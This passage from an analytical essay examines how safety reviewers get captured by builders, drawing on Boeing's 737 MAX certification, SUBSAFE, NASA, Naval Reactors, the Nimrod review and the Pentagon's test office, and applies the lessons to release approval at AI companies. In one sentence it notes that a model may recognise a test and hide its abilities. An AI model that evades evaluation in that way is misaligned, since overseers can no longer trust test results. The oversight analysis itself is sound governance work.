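A company can also weaken its reviewers by giving them so few staff or so little equipment that they have to trust the builders' own summaries. The expert panel heard that experienced members of Boeing's unit were leaving and that the company was not replacing them. Budgets also shrink for reasons unrelated to capture, so a list of the tests that reviewers requested and didn't get would be better evidence of capture than the size of the budget.

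### Future careers

A reviewer who hopes to become a manager has a reason to avoid annoying managers. Some members of Boeing's unit told the expert panel that after they raised concerns, their superiors behaved differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. The panel concluded that Boeing's reforms had not removed the risk that an unwelcome decision would limit a member's career.

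Internal audit is a useful comparison because many companies use it to train future managers. In 2011 William Messier and colleagues found that external auditors charged these companies higher fees. The external auditors also considered internal auditors in such posts less objective, though no less competent. This is evidence of lost trust, but the auditing itself may not have been worse. In 2015 Margaret Christ and colleagues looked more directly at results and found lower-quality financial reporting at companies that rotated staff through internal audit. Some other controls appeared to reduce the problem.

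Neither finding proves that the prospect of promotion corrupts auditors, because companies that rotate staff may differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts. Rotation also has benefits. Auditors who have worked elsewhere in the company know where to look, and managers who have worked in audit may take it more seriously. A safety team faces the same trade-off if it recruits engineers from product teams and expects them to go back.

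Schuett cites several studies of how hard internal auditors find it to stay independent, and notes that managers often influence them informally. Promotion is an obvious way to do this, and a company could check for it by tracking over several years whether reviewers who block a release are promoted less often than their colleagues.

### Dependence on the builders for information

Honest, well-paid reviewers can still approve something dangerous if nobody tells them about the danger. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, and considered the result catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, several members of Boeing's unit knew about this test between 2015 and 2018 and none told the FAA, though no rule specifically required them to.

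In 2016 another member asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly and how pilots would cope. Boeing decided that the design broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, but the FAA never heard about the question. The following year, a member failed to tell the agency that a warning meant to show when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the MAX fleet.

The member who questioned the repeated activation did what a good reviewer should do by raising the problem inside Boeing, but the concern never left the company. Under the ODA system, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the unit and the FAA's specialists, partly because the specialists had been getting too many questions. A review team commissioned by the FAA found that these layers prevented members from freely discussing their concerns with the agency. The team believed the FAA's own engineers would probably have seen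 the danger if they had known the details of MCAS.

The most direct way to detect this kind of capture is to compare what the builders knew on the day of approval with what the reviewers had received, which requires access to internal messages. The House inquiry had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and few boards would ever request that many. An easier method is to count how often users or outside testers report a serious problem that the builders already knew about.

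### Control over the thresholds

Builders can also influence a decision by changing which rules apply. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed whether to describe MCAS to outsiders as a new function or as an addition to an older system called speed trim. They worried that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A member of the unit approved describing it as part of speed trim. Boeing's lawyers later disputed the committee's account and said attendees had agreed at the meeting to keep using the name MCAS.

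If a product's category determines how much scrutiny it gets, its developers have an incentive to choose a category that gets less. The people who choose the category also have much of the reviewers' power, and the reviewers may apply every rule correctly and still miss the problem. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff concluded in a draft report on MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, that Boeing had complied with the regulations, both in its work on the system and in what it told the agency.

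A dated log of every change to a threshold or category would help reveal capture. An honest team will sometimes loosen a test because the old one was wrong. But if the changes nearly always loosen the rules and usually come soon after a product fails a test, the builders are probably in control, as the traders were when JPMorgan adopted its new risk model.

### Deadlines and undue pressure

In November 2016, when the MAX was close to certification, Boeing surveyed its unit about undue pressure. More than 520 members replied, and 39% said they had perceived it, four-fifths of them more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Members blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for the FAA while also serving as Boeing's technical experts.

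The Senate Commerce Committee described an employee named Kucera who was responsible both for testing engines on behalf of the FAA and for preparing the same engines to pass those tests.

The 39% figure is alarming but hard to interpret. The survey had no comparison group, and the House committee's report describes the result in one place as pressure that members had experienced and in another as "potential" pressure that they had perceived. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, instead emphasised that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but that is not very reassuring if more than a quarter are afraid to use it.

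Boeing repeated the survey in 2019 and got a 60% response rate, but did not release the full results, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. When the FAA did its own survey in 2021, 35% of the employees raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, Levin reported in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. This looks close to the 2016 result, but it represents only 11 people, because the FAA interviewed 32 out of about 1,400, as Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021) explained. Even if the FAA chose the 32 at random, the true share could have been between about 20% and 52%. Better evidence that the pressure was real came earlier that year, when Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for safety violations that included undue pressure on members of the unit.

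Surveys depend on people's willingness to complain, but deadline pressure also shows up in the records. If reviewers sign most approvals in the last few days before a launch, or tests planned for three weeks regularly finish in one, the schedule is probably determining how much they check. Another sign is work moving to a more convenient reviewer. The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing as the project went on.

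### A shared outlook

Reviewers who feel no pressure may still come to see a product as its builders do. Don Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that conflicts of interest usually bias auditors without their noticing. People find it easier to believe what suits them, so an auditor who wants to keep a client reads ambiguous accounts generously while feeling objective. Each small concession then makes the next seem normal. Moore and colleagues drew mainly on psychological research about judgement in general, so they explain how honest auditors could go wrong but not how often they do.

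If they are right, some common remedies will have little effect. Ethics training, fines and the random audits in economists' models of collusion all work best on people who know they are doing something wrong.

The FAA itself may have come to share Boeing's outlook, even though Boeing did not pay the FAA's staff. The House committee describes cases in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. In 2017, unions representing FAA staff complained that the office overseeing Boeing focused on the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight.

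A company could test for a shared outlook by giving some files to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided. Honest mistakes should make some reviews too strict and others too lenient. Suppose the two reviewers disagree on 20 files and the company's own reviewer is the more lenient on 17 of them. If each were equally likely to be the more lenient one, the company's reviewer would be more lenient on 17 or more files only about once in 800 tries. Someone should then look closely at those 17 files to see whether the company's reviewer was too lenient or the second reviewer too strict.

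### The case for delegation

The FAA has serious reasons for delegating. Boeing's engineers know the company's aircraft better than almost anyone at the agency could, and regulators worldwide rely on manufacturers' staff similarly. Without delegation, the FAA would have to hire many more engineers or certify aircraft much more slowly. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary after the crashes defended the system in early 2020.

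Defenders can also cite the US safety record. In 2018 the FAA noted that deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so the US record would not have reflected the consequences of approving that aircraft. The House committee thought this success had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

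Government reviewers would probably have faced pressure too. When a contractor surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification branch thought pressure from industry and other outsiders interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the aviation safety staff replied, and unhappy people may have been more likely to do so, but the result suggests that moving reviewers onto a public payroll removes only some sources of pressure.

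Delegation worsens the shortage of staff and expertise that is used to defend it, which makes the defence weaker. The FAA's review team thought that some of the agency's engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this, since people have less reason to study decisions they no longer make. Government auditors had found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors unrelated to serious safety risks.

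The FAA delegated more on the MAX than it had originally planned under ODA. It meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and stay directly involved with designs that were new or critical to safety, and MCAS was both. Boeing's case is therefore stronger evidence against letting a company's staff approve novel systems than against delegating routine checks. AI companies have more reason to worry about the first kind of delegation, because their most important releases are nearly always novel.

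### The reforms since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that changed who controls appointments to an aircraft designer's unit. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code has required the FAA to approve each new member the company selects. The agency has 30 days to decide, can withdraw its approval at any time, and may not hand the decision back to the company. The law also removed an earlier instruction to "delegate fully" certain functions to the company, according to CustomsMobile's notes on the amended law.

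The law also forbids supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with the unit's work and allows fines for those who do. Members must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and informs the FAA. Counsel Stack's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* defines interference as including "blatant or egregious" behaviour such as threats, as well as other duties that conflict with a member's work for the FAA. Kucera's double role would seem to fall under this definition. A manager who quietly passes over an awkward reviewer for promotion would be much harder to punish.

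The members still work for Boeing, and the expert panel's findings show that this matters. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and took part in over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so the change existed only "on paper". The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, but the company provided none. Separation had also made some members and other engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with each other. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

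The FAA also took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to operate. Boeing lost this power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of problems with production quality. The agency returned it gradually. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks, which freed inspectors to watch earlier stages of production (FAA, 2025).

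Boeing's staff and the FAA issued aircraft certificates in different weeks, which provided a simple test for capture. If Boeing's staff were more lenient, they should have found fewer problems in their weeks than the FAA did in its weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings about production quality whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates, and it let Boeing certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

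The result is encouraging, but Boeing's staff knew the agency was comparing them, and they may become less careful now that the comparison has ended. Checking a finished aircraft against an approved design is also easier than judging whether a new design is safe. The alternating weeks are therefore weak evidence of whether Boeing's unit would handle another system like MCAS better.

### Approvers at AI companies

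Most of these channels of capture exist at AI companies too. At OpenAI, for instance, leadership appoints the safety advisers, and the safety teams answer to an executive who also runs research.

The clearest gap is in the rules on financial interests. Anthropic bars the outsiders who review its Risk Reports from having a financial stake in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, such as family ties or a shared home. It also avoids reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But its policy sets no such rules for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the reports. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, co-founded the company and so presumably owns many shares.

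Anthropic may have conflict-of-interest rules in other documents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also appear to have no public rule that bars the people who approve releases from owning company shares. A complete ban would be hard to introduce, because AI companies pay many employees partly in shares and founders often hold senior posts. A company could more easily limit the rule to the few people with a veto and pay them in cash, or buy their shares at a price agreed before a review begins. The issue is becoming more important at OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when it reorganised its safety staff this summer.

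Anthropic's approvers also have some control over the thresholds. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy they apply, but the board has to approve the changes. The company also judges whether a model is capable enough to require an outside review. The other condition for an outside review is that the cuts to the public report are large, and this condition has a better safeguard. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that it applies, so one captured official can't block that decision.

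Anthropic promises to protect staff who report possible breaches of its policy, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are valuable, but a specialist who simply thinks a model is too dangerous has no breach to report, and the policy contains nothing specific to protect that person's chances of promotion.

All this shows that capture could happen at AI companies, but there is very little evidence about whether it has. None of the large developers is known to have published a survey of undue pressure on its safety staff, a count of the times executives rejected their advice, or figures on the later careers of people who objected. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against complete capture there, but one refusal reveals little about the releases that went ahead. Even a full list of refusals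 would be ambiguous, because a team that never blocks anything may be captured, or it may work so well with the builders that they fix every problem before the final review.

A survey like Boeing's would be cheap, and a company could have an outsider run it and publish the results. Boeing's experience suggests that companies will not volunteer this information. The public learned about the 2016 survey only after both crashes, when a whistleblower gave it to Congress.

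## Safeguards in military organisations

Armed forces use equipment that can kill its own crews, and most of it doesn't need a licence from an outside regulator. The people who check a new submarine or aircraft usually work for the same organisation as the people who want it in service. Safety teams at AI companies are in a similar position. Armed forces have tried several ways to protect these checkers, some of them more than 60 years old.

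### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The US Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and let in seawater, which damaged electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. Ice then probably blocked the compressed air that the crew needed to empty the ballast tanks and surface.

Tests during Thresher's last shipyard period had given warning of faulty pipe joints. Workers used a new ultrasonic method to check 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints, and 14% were below standard. They tested only as many as they could without delaying the submarine. If the other joints were no better, more than 400 were faulty, according to the congressional testimony of Rear Admiral Sullivan (2003), who was responsible for the technical requirements of submarine safety.

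Within two months of the sinking, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, presents it as a rare example of a safety programme that has worked for decades. SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping water out of the submarine and making sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with weapons, fires and the reactor. This narrow purpose guards against mission drift because it is fairly easy to tell whether a valve or a weld helps to keep water out.

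To certify a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. A weld needs an inspection record, for example, and a steel casting needs the results of its strength tests. Leveson notes that probability estimates don't qualify, because nobody can verify them. A joint that is probably sound but has no record does not pass. The rule still applies after launch, so anyone who opens a certified system for repairs has to document the work before the submarine can return to unrestricted diving.

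The Navy splits authority over each submarine among a programme manager, a technical authority and a safety office. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that the technical authority accepts. The engineers who make up the technical authority set the requirements and decide on exceptions. The safety office checks compliance and leads the audits. Any of the three can hold up certification, and disputes they can't settle go up the chain of command. The Navy appoints and pays them all, so the engineers and auditors are independent only because they don't answer to the programme manager.

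There are two main kinds of audit. Before a submarine's sea trials, auditors examine the evidence for that vessel. They also periodically visit shipyards, contractors and other organisations to check whether their working practices are good enough to produce safe submarines. An AI company could likewise check the file for each model and, separately, whether the team that produces those files still does its tests properly.

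According to Leveson, the United States lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification. The Navy had postponed some of the safety work to get the submarine back to sea sooner, and limited its diving depth instead. That was in effect an exemption, but the cause of the sinking is still disputed, so the postponed work may have had nothing to do with it.

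People can forge the required physical evidence. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for more than 240 batches of steel, many of them for submarine castings. The Navy's audits did not expose the fraud. A colleague noticed altered records in 2017, and the metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021. No submarine is known to have sunk or suffered a hull failure as a result, but the Navy had to spend money and time checking the affected parts.

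### The Columbia board's comparison with NASA

NASA, the US space agency, began comparing its safety methods with the Navy's in 2002. The exchange was still going on when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch. In the *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) from that July, NASA mourns the crew and then describes what the two organisations had learned from each other.

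Foam had hit space shuttles many times before the Columbia accident, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme's safety staff had failed to speak up and so could not provide the expected "checks and balances". The programme controlled its own engineering requirements and much of its safety staff's funding. It had also granted more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed for ten years.

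The board compared this with SUBSAFE. Both organisations had clear written requirements, but NASA waived its own more easily, while a submarine programme manager needed SUBSAFE's approval to adjust the Navy's. The Navy also had a separate organisation to check compliance. NASA's equivalent was a review before each flight, but the shuttle programme controlled the engineering and safety staff who took part. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, objected that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

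The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements, be the only body able to grant waivers, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. As Spaceflight Now noted in its summary of the report, the board also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level. The technical authority's most important power may be deciding what counts as an anomaly, because once the shuttle programme had classified foam strikes as routine, its reviewers had no reason to stop a launch because of them.

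NASA created a technical authority under its chief engineer, and the authority's limits became clear in June 2006. At the readiness review for the second shuttle flight after the accident, the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching because foam could still break off certain parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that another delay would put later flights under more schedule pressure, and that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted that the crew had this refuge and did not press their objection. The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

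The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, since risky launches usually succeed. But NASA had a record of who objected, why, and who overruled them, which was a clear improvement on the silence before the Columbia accident. No comparable record is public for OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, which is in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, both builds and regulates. It oversees the design of each ship's reactor, buys the equipment, sets the operating rules, trains the crews and decides whether everything is safe. Unlike US civilian power stations, naval reactors do not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By the programme's own count, its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident, which suggests that strict separation between building and regulating is not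 always necessary.

Naval Reactors separates technical control of the reactors from command of the ships. An admiral who needs a ship at sea cannot change the operating rules for its reactor. Naval Reactors also keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, who report directly to headquarters, so it doesn't have to rely on the contractors' accounts.

The director of Naval Reactors has unusually strong protection. The director serves for eight years, far longer than most senior naval appointments, under an executive order that President Ronald Reagan issued in 1982 and Congress later put into law. The director must have a technical background in nuclear propulsion and holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Both departments fund the programme, and the director has direct access to both secretaries. The secretaries choose the director with the president's approval,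 and neither can end the term early without the other's agreement, so a Navy secretary who wanted to remove an awkward director would have to persuade the energy secretary, whose main concern is not getting ships to sea.

When engineers at Naval Reactors disagree, the director makes the final technical decision. The Columbia board praised Naval Reactors for seeking out minority opinions and bad news, and for expecting managers to examine a proposal more critically themselves if nobody objected. It also noted that Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about NASA's 1986 Challenger accident.

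Part of the explanation may be that building reactors and regulating them conflict less here than usual. A serious reactor accident could lead foreign ports to turn away nuclear ships and might end the nuclear navy, so the builder has strong reasons to be careful. The Navy also won't lose customers to a competitor if a new reactor is a year late. Naval Reactors has worked on one family of technology since the late 1940s, and its engineers can test most parts to destruction before a reactor goes to sea.

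Civilian nuclear power in the same period is the best test of whether the Navy's arrangement generalises. The Atomic Energy Commission, which originally included Naval Reactors, both promoted and regulated the civilian industry. Critics argued that promotion was weakening regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency. The civilian industry had many companies competing to build quickly and no single owner that would suffer from every accident. AI companies look much more like that industry than like the Navy.

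Naval Reactors also depended heavily on one person for its first three decades. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it until 1982, was famous for demanding high standards from contractors. A Navy inquiry later found that he had accepted gifts worth about $67,000 over 16 years from General Dynamics, which built nuclear submarines. Rickover said the gifts had never affected a decision, and his long public fight with the company over submarine costs makes this believable. But Tirole's model predicts a risk of collusion when the same people deal with each other for a long time, and an eight-year term offers little protection against it.

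Naval Reactors has some outside oversight from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews new reactor designs but only as an adviser. Inspections also find problems that a clean accident record would not reveal. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped routine checks of the reactor's water chemistry and forged the records. Naval Reactors shows that a builder can regulate itself for a long time. It is weaker evidence that this would work at an AI company that gave its safety chief a renewable one-year term, as OpenAI does with its safety advisers.

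### Release to Service in Britain

British military aircraft need a Release to Service before they can fly regular missions. This document permits the armed forces to operate a type of aircraft and lists its limits, such as maximum weight and speed. For the Nimrod, a former Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, a project team in the Ministry of Defence was responsible for showing that the aircraft was safe. The team worked with the manufacturer, took independent technical advice and recommended what the release should permit. An authority within the air force then issued the release.

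On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably touched a pipe carrying very hot air, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. The government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to review the accident and how the Ministry of Defence had judged the aircraft safe.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems and the ministry's project team drew up with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Work began in 2001, when the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years, and most people involved assumed that it must be safe. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified, but gave the project team the impression that it had finished the work. The project team gave the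 task to someone too junior and did not supervise the work properly. QinetiQ approved the result without checking it adequately. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The Nimrod received very little independent checking, although on paper it had a builder, a responsible project team, an independent adviser (QinetiQ) and a separate releasing authority. Each could assume that another had done the difficult part. QinetiQ also had a reason not to challenge the project team too strongly, because the team was its customer.

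Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, during which the ministry came to care more about budgets than airworthiness. One former officer told the Review that people who wanted promotion had to master airworthiness in the 1990s, but budgets by 2004. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes the Review's recommendation that safety cases should be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the people who operate the equipment. This advice applies to AI companies too, because a Risk Report that few people can follow, or that a consultant wrote, would probably be a poor guide for the executives who have to approve it.

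#### The Military Aviation Authority

The ministry accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, according to Toy (2014), who was then head of regulation and certification at the new Military Aviation Authority. The authority began work on 1 April 2010 as an independent regulator for all military flying. It sets the rules, inspects the organisations that follow them and certifies new aircraft designs. The ministry still funds it and appoints its head, so it is independent of the air force and the project teams but not of the government.

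The ministry rejected four recommendations, including one to give the new authority the power to issue releases. That power stayed with the armed services. The drawback is that final approval rests with an organisation that wants the aircraft. But a regulator that issued releases would later have to inspect its own decisions, the conflict that the Institute of Internal Auditors warns about. Leaving approval with the services also prevents the people who decide to fly from treating safety as the regulator's responsibility.

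The reforms made named officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. A duty holder who thinks the risk is too high must reduce it, stop the flying or take the matter to a more senior duty holder, the most senior being the head of the service. If a project team and a duty holder disagree, both therefore know who decides. An AI company could similarly name the executive who accepts the remaining risk of each model.

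The ministry also arranged for outsiders to check the new regulator. In 2012, the MAA external audit panel compared what the ministry had promised for each of the Review's recommendations with what the authority had done. The panel's *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014* (2014) describes a second audit, in November 2014, of how the authority had responded to the first. Scheduling a second audit was a sensible precaution because reforms after an accident often fade once attention moves elsewhere.

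It is hard to say how much safer British military flying has become, because fatal accidents are rare and their causes vary. In July 2012 two Tornado jets collided off Scotland, killing three people, after years of delay in fitting a collision-warning system. The danger was well known, and the new structure had not removed it in time. But duty holders had been in place for only about two years, and one collision is not enough to judge whether they have made a difference since.

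### The Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether American weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after several weapons had performed badly in tests or in battle. The office has no part in developing or buying weapons, so the director is free to disagree with the people who buy them.

#### Independence in law

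The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lists the protections for the Pentagon official who oversees operational weapons testing. The president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent and must choose on fitness for the job, without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but has to give Congress the reasons. The director and staff are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons, may see any Pentagon records they consider necessary, and can send observers to tests. The director can also take concerns directly to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval. Congress added this right in 1994, a year after it deleted a stronger rule under which the director reported to the secretary personally.

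The office has limited power over releases. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, operational tests of a major weapon can't begin until the director approves the test plan in writing. After the tests, the director reports on whether they were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can't make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the defence secretary and Congress have the report. But the report doesn't have to be favourable, so the secretary can order full production even if the director finds that the weapon doesn't work.

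The director can therefore veto test plans and delay full production, but can't veto the weapon itself, which the country may need urgently. The director's power comes mostly from who reads the report. Congress must receive the same text as the secretary, who can add comments but can't edit it, so the people who control the money can see any disagreement.

The arrangement has had some success. In 1985 the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after tests that the new office had monitored. The services had traditionally paid little attention to planning their tests, but the National Academies reported that GAO had found that test design improved under the office's oversight.

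The gate on full production can be weak in practice, though. The F-35 fighter wasn't approved for full-rate production until March 2024, because its operational testing took years longer than planned. By then the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under the label of low-rate production. AI companies could get around a release gate in the same way, by giving a model to more and more customers in a "limited preview" while the final review continues.

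#### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the Pentagon's operational testing office. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. The office kept 30 of its 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of which had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It lost all but one of its senior executives, and contractor support ended within seven days, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

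Hegseth didn't need to change the law to make these cuts. The director kept the right to see any record and to speak to the secretary, but had far fewer people to read the records. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, since the armed services would still run their own tests. This is a fair point in the Pentagon's favour, because the cuts only removed a check on those tests.

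GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes in its first year, but that remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes had to oversee weapons outside their expertise. The office kept its legal right of access throughout, but it lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor that managed the data stopped work. It also lost some of the secure rooms that staff need for classified work.

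The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, there were about six programmes for each authorised civilian post (173 ÷ 30), compared with about two before the cuts (265 ÷ 126). The number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, which lowers the ratio to about four (173 ÷ 45).

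The loss of senior posts may have mattered as much as the loss of staff. According to GAO findings quoted by Warren and Norcross (2026), two Democratic members of Congress who oppose the cuts, senior executives had put the office on a more equal footing with the generals and admirals in charge of weapons programmes. These executives had also provided continuity when directors and administrations changed. A reviewer several ranks below the person under review will find it harder to get a meeting, and harder still to win an argument.

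Oversight of fast-track programmes is another gap. These programmes let the Pentagon buy weapons more quickly by skipping some of the traditional steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to watch them more closely, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list. Staff worried that the armed services could choose the fast track to avoid testing requirements, much as the Missile Defense Agency's exemption allowed it to avoid others.

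GAO's findings describe a greater risk of faulty weapons reaching troops, but they include no confirmed case in which the smaller office missed a fault the larger one would have caught. Such a case might take years to appear, and with fewer people looking for faults, it might never be reported.

#### What has followed

Congress reacted in December 2025 with a law that supported the director's office but also reduced its control over testing. It required the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and allowed the director to hire research centres for help. It also created an alternative testing route for new software programmes, certain hardware and any other programmes the secretary selects. Programmes on this route don't need a test plan approved by the director or the usual operational test before full production. The director still gets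 unrestricted access to the raw data and assesses it throughout the programme's life.

There is a reasonable case for this route. Software changes every few weeks, so a single large test before production is weak evidence about the version soldiers will use a year later. AI companies have the same problem with models they update frequently. But continuous assessment needs more analysts than a single large test, and Congress gave this job to an office that had just lost most of its staff.

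On 30 July 2026 Amy Henninger, the office's director since March, restricted public access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, the office's most valuable tool. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reported that readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

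That concern is plausible, because AI models are good at combining scattered information. But restricting old reports may not help much, since anyone who wanted them had years to download them. Warren and Norcross argued that the law requires unclassified reports so that the public can read them. The section that created the office requires an unclassified version for Congress and doesn't mention a website, though Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) states that the Pentagon is legally required to publish the reports online.

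Congress can still read the office's findings, so the office has not lost its main audience. But journalists and outside experts, who often explain to members of Congress which findings matter, have lost access. The office can't veto anything, so having fewer readers reduces its influence. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft defence bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the office's deputy directors, whose senior posts the reorganisation eliminated.

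### Safeguards that recur

The table compares the arrangements as they stand in late 2026.

| | SUBSAFE | Naval Reactors | Release to Service | Pentagon's test office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the builders or buyers? | Yes, but within the Navy | No | Partly; the service that flies the aircraft releases it | Yes |
| Strongest power | Withhold certification | Refuse approval | Refuse release | Delay full production until it has reported |
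| Protection for the person in charge | Ordinary naval appointment | Eight-year term; both secretaries must agree to end it | Ordinary military appointment | President must explain a dismissal to Congress |
| Who checks the checker | Senior Navy officials | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as adviser on designs | Military Aviation Authority | Congress and GAO |

The most consistent safeguard is to give control of the requirements, and of exceptions to them, to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. SUBSAFE works this way, as does Naval Reactors in relation to the fleet, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended the same for NASA. Anthropic's board already has to approve changes to the company's rules. The Navy's practice suggests that the board should also get a list of every exception and who granted it.

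Evidence that another person can check is almost as common. SUBSAFE requires it, and the law gives the Pentagon's test office access to raw data. The Nimrod safety case lacked it, and its readers relied on BAE Systems' account of how much work was complete. AI safety teams can't fully copy SUBSAFE's standard. A pressure test shows whether a pipe leaks, but a test for hidden abilities in a model may miss them because the test is poor or the model recognises it. A company can still require the logs of each test, the exact model version and the name of the person who ran the test.

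Several of these bodies also have protected access to top leaders, but the Pentagon's experience shows that this isn't enough on its own. The director of its test office had statutory independence, a right to any record and direct access to the secretary, yet the secretary still removed three-quarters of the office's posts. Naval Reactors is better protected because two departments share responsibility for it. A company could imitate this by letting its board set the safety team's budget for several years at a time, so that the chief executive couldn't cut it after an unwelcome decision.

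These arrangements differ widely in who makes the final decision. SUBSAFE's safety staff can stop a submarine from sailing, whereas the Pentagon's testers can only report their findings. This difference seems to fit the risks fairly well. Holding a submarine in port for another week does relatively little harm, while an army at war may prefer a flawed weapon to none. Most AI releases are closer to the submarine case, because delaying them also does relatively little harm.

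### What accident records can prove

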